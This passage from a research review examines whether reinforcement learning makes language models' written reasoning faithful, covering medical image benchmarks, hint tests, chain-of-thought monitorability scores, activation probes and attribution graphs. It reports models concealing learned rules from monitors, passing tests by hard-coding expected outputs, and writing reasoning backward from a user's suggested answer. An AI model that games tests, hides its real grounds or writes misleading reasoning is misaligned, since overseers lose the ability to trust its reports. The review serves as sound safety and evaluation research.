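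Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the second term, they replaced each image with one that looked very similar but had a different recorded answer. They call the resulting model CORAL.

| Version | Accuracy, right image | Accuracy, shuffled image | Accuracy, no image | Answers changed after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 48% |
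| Trained on text | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 50% |
| Trained on images | 58.8% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 40% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 30% |

CORAL was 6.7 points more accurate than the original model, with an interval from about 1 to 12.5 points. It answered 6 percent of questions incorrectly with the correct image but correctly with a shuffled one, down from 14 percent for the original. But CORAL changed its answer after shuffling far less often than the original, even though training had rewarded it for changing answers. Zafar and colleagues report this as an unfavourable result. Shuffling the images lowered CORAL's accuracy by 16.5 points, compared with 12.8 for the original, but this difference could be due to chance.

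The method for choosing replacement images may be part of the problem. In these benchmarks, each recorded answer applies to the question that came with its image. For example, the training question might be "Is the liver normal?" with the answer yes, while the replacement scan comes with the question "Is there a fracture?" and the answer no. The recorded answers differ, but the second scan may also show a normal liver. The training would then reward the model for changing a correct answer. Some pairs had the maximum similarity score of 1.00, so they may have been copies of the same image.

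Another limit of the study, which Zafar and colleagues acknowledge, is that its training and test benchmarks overlap. The largest gain, 15 points, was on PMC-VQA, one of the training sources. The 6-point gain on VQA-RAD, which was not a training source, could be due to chance. CORAL also answers without writing any reasoning, so a doctor would have had no explanation to read even if the training had fully succeeded.

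The July paper's figures for the three older models are the same ones reported in March, so they do not replicate the March study. But the March paper describes shuffling as using a random image from the same benchmark, while the July paper describes it as cutting the original image into small squares and rearranging them. These procedures are unlikely to give identical results, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

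The scores with no image at all are new. Removing the image lowered the original model's score by 22 points and the image-trained version's by only 4. Part of this difference may come from a change in how the model responds when the image is missing. The original scored 34.5 percent without the image, which is worse than guessing if most of the questions are yes-or-no, so it probably often declined to answer or asked for the image. That is the right response to a missing scan, but a reward for correct answers would discourage it.

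### ChexReason and the gain that did not travel

Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, tested whether a gain from reinforcement learning carries over to data from other sources. They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, to list the findings on a chest X-ray, first with supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 X-rays with written reasoning and then with GRPO on another 1,000. They call the final model ChexReason.

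The GRPO reward was the overlap between the predicted and correct findings. One version also deducted points for responses below a set length, so longer reasoning from a model trained with that version may be only a result of the penalty.

They tested each stage on X-rays from two collections, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The training X-rays came from a third collection, which uses CheXpert's system of labels. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each finding, with all findings weighted equally. F1 is high only when a model catches most cases of a finding and raises few false alarms. GRPO raised macro-F1 by 23 percent on CheXpert and lowered it by 19 percent on the NIH data.

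Both percentages compare ChexReason with the model after supervised fine-tuning. The table also includes MedGemma before any of this training. The middle column averages the CheXpert scores over only the nine findings that the NIH test also covers.

| Stage | CheXpert, all 14 findings | CheXpert, nine shared findings | NIH, nine findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma before training | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
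| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| After GRPO (ChexReason) | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 |

After both stages, the model scored slightly worse on CheXpert than it had at the start and no better on the NIH data. On CheXpert, GRPO mostly reversed losses from the supervised stage. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from one finding, lung opacity, whose score fell from 0.748 to 0.161 in the supervised stage and recovered to 0.743 with GRPO. The NIH test does not include lung opacity. On the nine findings both tests share, GRPO raised the CheXpert score by only one point out of 100 and lowered the NIH score by almost six.

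The gap between 23 and −19 percent therefore partly reflects a difference between two lists of findings. The score still fell on the NIH data, but that result rests on 488 images, and Berger and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. They suggest that GRPO fitted the model to CheXpert's labelling conventions. They see a similar failure in NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a larger-scale effort by Nvidia, which scored 0.755 on CheXpert and 0.297 on the NIH data, but they didn't test that model before its reinforcement stage. MedGemma's score was also a third lower on the NIH data than on CheXpert without any GRPO, so a low NIH score alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

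### Reasoning written from a known answer

Google's Gemini 2.5 served as the teacher model and wrote the reasoning for ChexReason's supervised stage. Berger and colleagues gave it each X-ray's correct labels and told it to write as if it were reasoning independently. Radiologists reviewed its reasoning for 100 X-rays, and the team refined the instructions until the reasoning was medically sound.

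Such traces are rationalisations, because the teacher was given the answer and asked to write text that leads to it. If the label is pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), the trace will include signs of pneumothorax whether or not the teacher could have found them. If the label is wrong, a well-written trace will describe something that isn't on the X-ray. The radiologists' review could make the traces more medically correct and plausible, but it could not make them an account of how the teacher reached the answer, because the teacher started with it.

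By supplying the known answer, the developers had in effect planted a hint, as in a hint test, but they asked for an explanation that hid it. They then used 2,000 of these explanations as examples to imitate. OncoReason's reference texts, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote, were also based on known answers.

Unlike its teacher, the student model doesn't see the labels. It writes its reasoning before its answer, so it could in principle use the reasoning to reach the answer. It could also choose a label from the image first and then write the kind of text that usually precedes that label. Both processes fit the training examples equally well. The written reasoning was mostly unnecessary for predicting the labels. When Berger and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma to output only labels, it did about as well on validation data as the version that reasoned, with a macro-F1 of 0.241 against 0.253, and it did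 better when common findings counted for more.

### Narrow gains and unused descriptions

The ChexReason results and the image swaps are evidence of different failures. A model's gains can fail to transfer even if its reasoning is perfectly faithful. Suppose a model has learned one hospital's habit of labelling any faint haze as lung opacity. Its explanation could correctly give the haze as the reason for the label, and the model could still score badly at a hospital with stricter rules. Berger and colleagues didn't test whether ChexReason's explanations reflect how it reaches its labels.

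The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained showed the opposite pattern. It did well on held-out questions from the same benchmark, but it received no images, so none of its descriptions could have come from an X-ray. Good performance on new questions alone therefore doesn't show that a model's descriptions are based on the image.

Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, offer an explanation for why the gains are narrow. They applied reinforcement learning to one task at a time, such as naming organs on CT images. Accuracy rose on that task and often on other views of the same organs, but hardly changed on other kinds of images, such as microscope slides. The gains were largest where the model could already find the right answer at least once in 16 attempts, and training mostly made the model more likely to give that answer on its first attempt.

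They also trained small classifiers on the output of the part of the model that processes images, to measure how much diagnostic information it contained. Supervised medical training generally increased this information. A model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning did not consistently improve on the original Qwen model. For example, its results were better on retinal photographs but worse on breast images. If such a model describes a scan in more detail after training, that doesn't necessarily mean it is extracting more information from the image.

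## Whether models disclose more as reinforcement learning proceeds

Researchers can save copies of a text model at intervals during reinforcement learning and give each copy the same test of whether it discloses hints in its prompt. Disclosure increases in some runs, mostly within the first few hundred steps, and decreases in others. Models also rarely mention rules they learned during this training.

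### The monitorability score

Counting the traces that mention a hint is not enough. A model that always mentioned the hint, whether or not it followed it, would get full marks, but a reader couldn't tell which answers to distrust. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI address this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). In their method, a second language model, the monitor, reads each response and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The score multiplies two rates:

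$$\text{monitorability} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of all other answers that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose a model answers the chest-pain question 100 times without a note and 100 times with a note that a Stanford professor favours heart attack. The model answers heart attack 10 times without the note and 50 times with it, so the note accounts for about 40 of the 50. The monitor flags 24 of the 50, which makes the sensitivity 24/40, or 0.6. It also wrongly flags 5 of the 50 responses that gave another answer despite the note, and 10 of the 100 written without the note. The specificity is therefore 0.9 in both groups, and the score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the two specificities differed, the formula would use their geometric mean. A monitor that flagged everything or nothing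 would score 0, and one that flagged each response with a 50% chance would score at least 0.25.

### Gains that depend on the training data

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, used this score to track two small open models through 800 steps of GRPO. One was Qwen3-4B, and the other was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Both could already write long reasoning traces. The training data were mathematics, code, science, instruction-following tasks (where a program checks whether the response obeys a stated constraint), or a mixture. The reward favored correct answers, with a small bonus for format, and nothing in it concerned hints.

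The tests included science, code and general questions, among them almost 200 from MedQA. The hint was a professor's opinion, leaked grading code, or a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The table shows the average change in score across both models.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following alone | 0.17 | 0.03 |
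| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code alone | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics alone | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science alone | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably overestimated. Each one is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the best of several noisy scores will usually beat a single one even if nothing has changed. The later gains are measured from that early peak, which is a harder baseline to beat. The 0.06 gain for science could therefore be noise, though the gains of 0.15 and 0.17 are less likely to be.

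Developers who fine-tune a medical model usually train on one domain, so the single-domain rows are the most relevant to them. Scores in those rows did not rise after step 300, except slightly for code and instruction-following. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its score slightly on science questions, and substantially on code questions and on a test where the prompt pressures the model to hide information it has. But Xiong and colleagues did not train any model on medical questions. They used MedQA only as a test, and the table averages its scores with those from other tests. The results are a reason not to assume that medical training increases disclosure, but they don't measure its effect.

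Adding instruction-following tasks afterwards might help. Xiong and colleagues added them after 600 steps on the other three kinds of data. The peak score was 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 for models that never trained on instruction-following. The extra stage also made training longer, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the type of data.

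### Higher scores and longer traces

Rising benchmark scores did not reliably predict more disclosure. In the smaller model, copies that were better at mathematics tended to have higher monitorability scores there, but the correlation was often negative in other domains. In Qwen3-4B, the correlation was negative for mathematics and positive for code. Instruction-following training made the smaller model disclose more, but its benchmark performance fell substantially.

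Longer reasoning is not a good sign in itself, although OpenAI's tutorial treated it as one. Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics with three limits on response length. As the limit rose from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the average monitorability score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, even though the model solved slightly more problems. The difficulty of the training problems had a larger effect. The average score was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on problems that a model solves in at most half of 16 attempts.

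### Why disclosure might rise

Xiong and colleagues found that one internal change accompanying the gains was a narrower range of responses. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. With only two possible tokens, entropy is about 0.69 if they are equally likely and about 0.06 if one has a probability of 99 percent. On MedQA, copies of the smaller model that had lower entropy had higher monitorability scores (a correlation of about −0.82). Xiong and colleagues suggest that training settles the model into a few regular patterns of reasoning, which are easier to monitor.

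They also measured attention, the weight a transformer gives each earlier token when processing a new one. Monitorability scores were higher in copies where the trace and the answer gave more weight to the prompt, and tended to be lower where the answer gave more weight to the trace. If the gains came from answers depending more on the written reasoning, we would expect scores to be higher where the answer gave more weight to the trace.

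Because the hint is part of the prompt, a model that draws more on its prompt will probably mention hints more often, even if its reasoning trace has no more effect on the answer than before. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

The evidence for this account is correlational. Two quantities that both drift during training will correlate even if neither affects the other, and attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses. Xiong and colleagues ran a more direct test, which partly contradicts the account. They altered the conclusion of a trace and checked whether the model's answer followed the altered version. For Qwen3-4B, the copies with higher monitorability scores were also more likely to follow the altered trace on most tasks. For the smaller model, the relationship held for mathematics but was less consistent on general questions.

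Disclosure does not always rise, even early in training. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on mathematics problems without hints and tested it with wrong hints throughout training. Among the responses that followed a hint, the share that acknowledged it fell as training went on. A modified training method kept disclosure high. The model followed wrong hints about as often under both methods, so the rate of hint-following does not explain the difference in disclosure.

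### Reasoning models and conventional models

The most favourable evidence about disclosure comes from fully trained models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave three reasoning models and seven conventional ones general-knowledge questions with seven types of cue. Among the answers that a cue changed, they counted those whose trace described the cue's influence and excluded those whose trace only repeated the cue.

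When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built on the same base. Google's reasoning model reached 68 percent and Alibaba's reached 47 percent, while the best conventional model reached 13 percent. In another test, a black square marked the right option in the solved examples and a possibly wrong one in the final question. The reasoning models disclosed this cue 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the best conventional model. When the user replied that the answer seemed wrong and asked "Are you sure?", disclosure was close to zero for all models.

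The advantage is large, and it remained after Chua and Evans accounted for false positives. But it doesn't show that rewarding correct answers caused the disclosure, because DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in all of their training after the shared base model. One comparison suggests that a model can learn to disclose influences by imitation. DeepSeek fine-tuned a conventional Llama model on R1's traces, without reinforcement learning on reasoning. This model described the professor's influence 48 percent of the time, while the original Llama almost never did.

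Chua and Evans suggest that conventional models are less open because developers have rewarded them for how their whole response reads, including the reasoning. To test this, they asked GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer but differed in whether they admitted the cue's influence. Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the higher rating to the response that didn't admit it 63 to 71 percent of the time, depending on which model wrote the pair. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o is a stand-in for the graders that developers actually used. If the hypothesis is right, rewarding correct answers helps mainly because the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads, and a medical grader that also scores how polished the reasoning sounds could discourage disclosure.

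### Rules that the training teaches

In a hint test, the researchers add the influence after training, whereas a model learns a benchmark shortcut during training. The loan experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* is closer to the shortcut case. The model never gave nationality as a reason, though its traces mentioned nationality in 42.8 percent of cases before training and 43.9 percent afterwards, usually while summarising the application.

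The researchers repeated the training with rules that depended on gender, age, education, occupation or net income. The model learned almost all of these rules, and its decisions then depended almost entirely on the rule it had learned. Training only modestly changed how often the model cited the deciding attribute as a reason in its traces, with increases for some rules and decreases for others. Income was the only attribute it cited often, perhaps because income is an obvious reason to grant or refuse a loan.

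The direction of these changes fits the algebra of GRPO. Citations of an attribute tended to become more common if, before training, the traces containing them were right more often than other traces, and rarer if they were right less often. No trace gave nationality as a reason, so training had no such citations to reinforce. The researchers call the work preliminary. They tested one chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing protected attributes, and found it hard to define when a trace uses an attribute as a reason.

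A larger study found a similar result with reasoning models. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on three tasks, once with the right reward and once with a wrong one. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the wrong reward favoured responses that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two equally good responses, and the wrong reward favoured choosing the one from Google's Gemini.

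By the end of training, models with the wrong reward showed the behaviour it favoured 87 percent of the time on average, compared with 5 percent for models with the right reward. The monitor flagged only 18 percent of these cases. The average monitorability score was 0.13, about half what a coin toss would score. In the word-limit task, models mostly reasoned in their traces about how to stay within the limit, then wrote up to three times as many words as the limit allowed. Yan and Hewitt mainly found that disclosure stayed low while the unwanted behaviour became more common, although their title says "degrades".

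The reward contradicted the prompt, which is rare in medical benchmarks and could have affected the result. To test this, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so that nothing contradicted the reward. The average score hardly changed, falling from 0.21 to 0.19, although one of the three models improved.

Jia and colleagues also found that models rarely disclosed shortcuts they had learned through ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right three-quarters of the time. The model learned to follow the hint even when it was wrong, but seldom mentioned the hint in its traces. They then altered the hint in either the prompt or the trace. As training proceeded, altering the prompt had a growing effect on the answer relative to altering the trace. In a separate task, a model learned to pass a program's visible tests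 by hard-coding the expected outputs, and it almost never disclosed this in its reasoning.

### Whether the answer follows edited reasoning

A model can disclose a hint even when its reasoning trace has little effect on its answer, so two other studies edited the trace to measure that effect.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted a flawed argument at the start of a model's trace and let the model continue. The model passed if it responded coherently, either by following the argument to its conclusion or by explaining what was wrong with it. They compared released versions of two model families. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate from 60 to 46 percent for MiMo-7B and from 61 to 51 percent for Olmo-3-7B. When MiMo's developer applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the rate hardly changed (59.3 percent before and 58.7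 after).

Some of the failures that Han and colleagues describe are silent corrections, in which the model reaches the right answer without explaining why it abandoned a flawed argument. Rewarding correct answers encourages this. Such a model may be more useful to a doctor than one that follows bad reasoning, but its trace doesn't explain its answer.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, got a more favourable result when they trained four small models to write their reasoning as an executable graph instead of prose. Each step names an operation and its inputs, so a program can run the graph. A graph for a drug dose, for example, might multiply 60 kilograms by 5 milligrams per kilogram and then divide the resulting 300 milligrams into two doses. The researchers edited the graph and checked whether the model's stated answer changed to match. They also required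 the answer to match the graph before the edit.

On competition mathematics, the models met both conditions 21 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 40 percent after reinforcement learning. The rate also rose from 44 to 48 percent on synthetic word problems and from 49 to 52 percent on logic puzzles, though the four models differed by more than these two increases.

The exception was a set of school word problems in which the researchers had redefined the arithmetic symbols, where the rate was zero before and after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B wrote graphs that gave the right result under the new definitions 44 percent of the time, but its stated answer was right only 0.2 percent of the time. In 42 percent of cases, it gave the answer to the original problem, which it had probably memorised. Public medical exam questions carry the same risk, since a model may have seen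 them with their answers before fine-tuning.

The reward in this study included points for agreement between the stated answer and the graph. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen the link between reasoning and answer when developers reward that link, but not that rewarding correct answers alone would do so.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the four studies that followed disclosure through training or measured it in models trained for the purpose.

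| Study | Starting model | What influenced the answer | Disclosure with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Reasoning | Hint in the test prompt | Usually rose early, then stalled |
| Jia and colleagues, mathematics | Chat | Hint in the test prompt | Fell |
| *Do models say what they learn?* | Chat | Rule learned in training | Changed little |
| Yan and Hewitt | Reasoning | Rule learned in training | Stayed low |

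The source of the influence probably explains much of the difference. Yan and Hewitt observe that models mainly reason about what is in their prompts. A hint is in the prompt, so the trace often mentions it and the monitor can match the two, but a rule learned from reward is not in the prompt. The monitor in a hint test is also given the hint, whereas Yan and Hewitt's monitor was given only the intended task and had to detect that the model was pursuing something else.

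The starting model matters too. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight kinds of puzzle where the traces had almost no influence on the answer. When they applied reinforcement learning directly, their measure of the trace's causal importance fell from about 0.10 to 0.05. When they first fine-tuned the model on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model, the measure rose to about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning. They measured influence on the answer rather than disclosure, but their result may help explain why Xiong and colleagues, whose models had already learned to write long traces, saw gains on mathematics while Jia and colleagues did not.

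A trace can have one of those properties without the other. In the loan experiment, most decisions followed the trace even when the researchers switched the applicant's nationality, yet the trace never stated the rule. The model would therefore fail a hint test but largely pass a test that edits the trace.

The invented "surgeon" shortcut is more like the loan rule than a professor's hint. The model learns it from the reward, the question doesn't present it as advice, and the model can use it without writing any steps. Hint tests before and after medical fine-tuning could therefore show that the model acknowledges following professors' hints more often, even if it never mentions using the surgeon shortcut.

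## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who edit a question or a trace can find only the influences they think to test. They would be unlikely to discover the invented surgeon shortcut this way unless they already suspected the word "surgeon". Researchers can also study the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They can use activations to find out what information the model had before it wrote any reasoning, and change them to see whether the answer changes. This requires the model's weights, so outsiders can do it only with open models, and a hospital that fine-tuned o4-mini through OpenAI's service could not have done it.

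### Probes and forced answers

To build a probe for a model's answer, researchers record the model's activations as it writes responses to many questions. They train a small classifier to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, from these activations. They then apply the classifier at successive points in the model's traces on new questions to see how early it can predict the answer.

The simplest probes read the activations of a single token. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used an attention probe, which combines the activations of all the tokens so far. In its simplest form:

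$$P(\text{answer}) = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t\Big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} e^{q \cdot h_s}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation of token $t$ at one layer and $T$ is the number of tokens so far. Training fits $q$, which determines the weight $\alpha_t$ of each token, and $W$, which turns the weighted sum of activations into a score for each option. The softmax converts the scores into probabilities. On new four-option questions, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer 88 percent of the time, averaged over all points in the trace, compared with 32 percent for a single-token probe.

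A powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model, and Goodfire's control does not rule this out. Goodfire trained an identical probe on random labels and took its score of 28 percent as evidence against this possibility. But a probe trained on random labels learns nothing that would help it on new questions, so it would score near chance however powerful it was.

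Forced early answering is a better check because the model itself supplies the answer. Researchers cut the trace after a paragraph, add the end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and read the probability the model gives each option. However, models don't normally stop in the middle of a thought, so the cut may produce unusual behaviour. Goodfire suspects this is why forced answers from small models were less accurate than probes.

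### Answers that precede the reasoning

Goodfire compared both methods with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace up to the same point and named the option the model seemed to favour. Goodfire tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux is a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and many of the questions mainly require recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps.

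On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Goodfire summarised the difference by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and averaging the gap between the curves' slopes.

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
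|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The average slope of a curve is its total rise divided by its length. If we count the whole trace as one unit, 0.417 means roughly that the monitor's accuracy rose 42 points more than the probe's, because the probe's accuracy had little room to rise.

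The value of 0.012 means that the text and the activations changed at about the same pace. The text could still have left out some of what the model had worked out. If the probe's accuracy rose from 40 to 90 percent while the monitor's rose from 10 to 60, the measure would be zero, even though the monitor stayed 30 points behind throughout. The contrast between benchmarks is also much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose GPQA value is about half its MMLU value.

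The monitor had instructions to answer "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned towards an option, while the probe always picked one. This difference probably exaggerates the gap on both benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why the gap was so much larger on MMLU.

On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe assigned one option a probability of more than 90 percent before R1 had written anything. The probe's confidence did not change as R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Goodfire calls such text performative. On a question about Python, the probe's top answer was at first the one for an old version of the language. It switched at about the point where R1 wrote that the question specified a newer version.

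Much of the text also added little to accuracy. Goodfire stopped R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95 percent and used the probe's answer. On MMLU, this kept 97 percent of the accuracy with 68 percent fewer tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80 percent kept the same share of accuracy with half the tokens.

Probes and forced answers can show when a model reached its answer, but not what it based the answer on. An explanation written after an early answer can therefore still be true. A model might reach a diagnosis of aortic dissection from the unequal blood pressures before it writes anything, then correctly cite them as the reason. If it relied on the word "surgeon" instead, a probe could find the answer just as early.

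### Changes of course in the trace

R1 and GPT-OSS changed course less often in responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout, which suggests that phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" are more than a habit of style. Goodfire had Gemini mark the steps where a trace corrected itself, reconsidered or reported a sudden insight. In the 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90 percent, these steps made up 2.0 percent of the total, compared with 4.5 percent in the rest. The figures for GPT-OSS were 5.3 and 9.6 percent.

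So the phrases carry some information about doubt, but Goodfire overstates this when it writes in its abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The published figures, combined with the overall rates, imply that about 15 percent of R1's changes of course, and about 10 percent of GPT-OSS's, came in responses where the probe was confident throughout.

The timing also varied between models and datasets. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA. GPT-OSS seemed to reconsider more often before the jumps than after them. The results also depended on the number of steps and the size of jump that Goodfire chose. If a model's traces show more reconsideration after fine-tuning, a developer therefore can't assume that each instance marks an internal change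 in the answer the model favors.

### What this suggests for medical exams

Medical exam questions mix recall with inference. Goodfire's results suggest that a model will often have the answer to a recall question before it starts writing, and that its reasoning trace will matter more on questions that require several steps of inference.

This inference needs its own test. MMLU includes some medical subjects, but Goodfire's comparison averages over the whole benchmark, and GPQA contains no clinical cases. Researchers could sort MedQA questions by the number of links they require, then run probes and forced answers on each group.

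Running the same test before and after reinforcement fine-tuning would be even more useful, because training could move the results in either direction. Goodfire found that larger models reached their MMLU answers earlier, probably because they can recall more. Average probe accuracy was 55 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, 73 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one and 88 percent for R1 itself. If fine-tuning teaches a small medical model to recall more answers, its score will rise while its written reasoning becomes less necessary. If it instead teaches the model to work through harder cases, the written reasoning could become more important. Goodfire compared finished models, so its study doesn't show which of these happens.

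### Attribution graphs

To learn why a model gave an answer, researchers need to follow the intermediate steps of its computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this in *Circuit Tracing*. It breaks activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as pregnancy or the number 4. The method has four stages:

1. Researchers train a more interpretable component to imitate the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Substituting it for the originals gives a replacement model built from features.
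2. They run one prompt through the replacement model, record which features become active, and label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of influences that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer.
4. They suppress or strengthen features in the original model to check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

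Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the source of the addition example that Barez and colleagues cite. In another example, a user asked for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine is 0.8, that 5 times 0.8 is 4, and that 4 is therefore correct.

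The graph showed no sign of the model calculating a cosine. The model got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer of 4, which it had to reach after multiplying by 5, but it wrote the steps as if it were working forwards. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755 and the correct answer is 3. When the problem contained an easy square root instead of the cosine, the graph showed the model computing it. The two written solutions have the same form, so a reader could not tell from the text which one came from a calculation.

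A comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, compares this to how the model writes rhymes, where it picks the final word first and then writes a line that leads to it. A hint test could also have caught the cosine case, by changing the user's number and checking whether the trace mentioned it, but the graph also shows the exact step where the hint entered. In medicine, the equivalent would be a model that reads a suspected diagnosis in a referral letter and then reports a borderline finding as positive because the diagnosis requires it.

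Lindsey and colleagues' medical example is more encouraging. The model read a description of a pregnant woman with pain in the right upper abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and had to name one further symptom a doctor should ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

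The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, but the graph contained features for it. The patient's symptoms activated these features, which then activated features for the two signs. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. The model had used a diagnosis it had not written down to choose its question.

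A written explanation that included "I suspect pre-eclampsia" would therefore have named a real cause of the answer. But this evidence comes from one prompt in one finished model, and Lindsey and colleagues did not test how reinforcement learning changes such steps. They also report that the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes capture a small part of what the model does. This is partly because the replacement model only approximates the original, and because the graphs don't show why attention moves information from one token to another.

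### Suppressing shortcuts in clinical text models

Researchers can also use features to remove a shortcut. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, did this with two models that read hospital discharge notes and predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. Such a model might learn from templates, separators and standard phrases that happen to correlate with death at one hospital. The study shows what an explanation based on activations might look like, but it is not evidence about reinforcement learning or reasoning traces, because Mu and Chen trained the models by supervised learning and the models output a risk without written reasoning.

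Mu and Chen found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h_t \approx \sum_j z_{t,j}\, w_j$$

$h_t$ is the activation of token $t$, $w_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, and $z_{t,j}$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training makes the sum as close as possible to $h_t$ while allowing only a few features to be active at once. This dictionary had 8,192 features, with 64 active per token.

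Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then read the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly, described the feature, and judged whether it related to mortality. Mu and Chen repeated this three times. They suppressed a feature only if all three runs called it unrelated to mortality and classed it as an artefact of formatting or of the removal of patients' names and other identifying details. During fine-tuning, they subtracted these features from the activations:

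$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t - \sum_{j \in \text{artefacts}} z_{t,j}\, w_j$$

For example, if a row of dashes activates a "separator line" feature with strength 2, the method subtracts twice that feature's direction from the activation. The rest stays unchanged, including whatever the dictionary didn't capture.

The table shows how well each version ranked patients by risk. The score (AUROC) is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing gives 0.5. The layer is where Mu and Chen inserted the autoencoder, and they trained only the layers above it.

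| Model | Standard fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from the notes | Artefact features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |

Suppression improved three of the four scores slightly, but for one of those three, deleting the artefacts from the notes did almost as well. A control provides better evidence that the features mean something. Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artefact features and mortality-related features. Blocking the artefact features improved the predictions, while blocking the mortality-related features made them worse.

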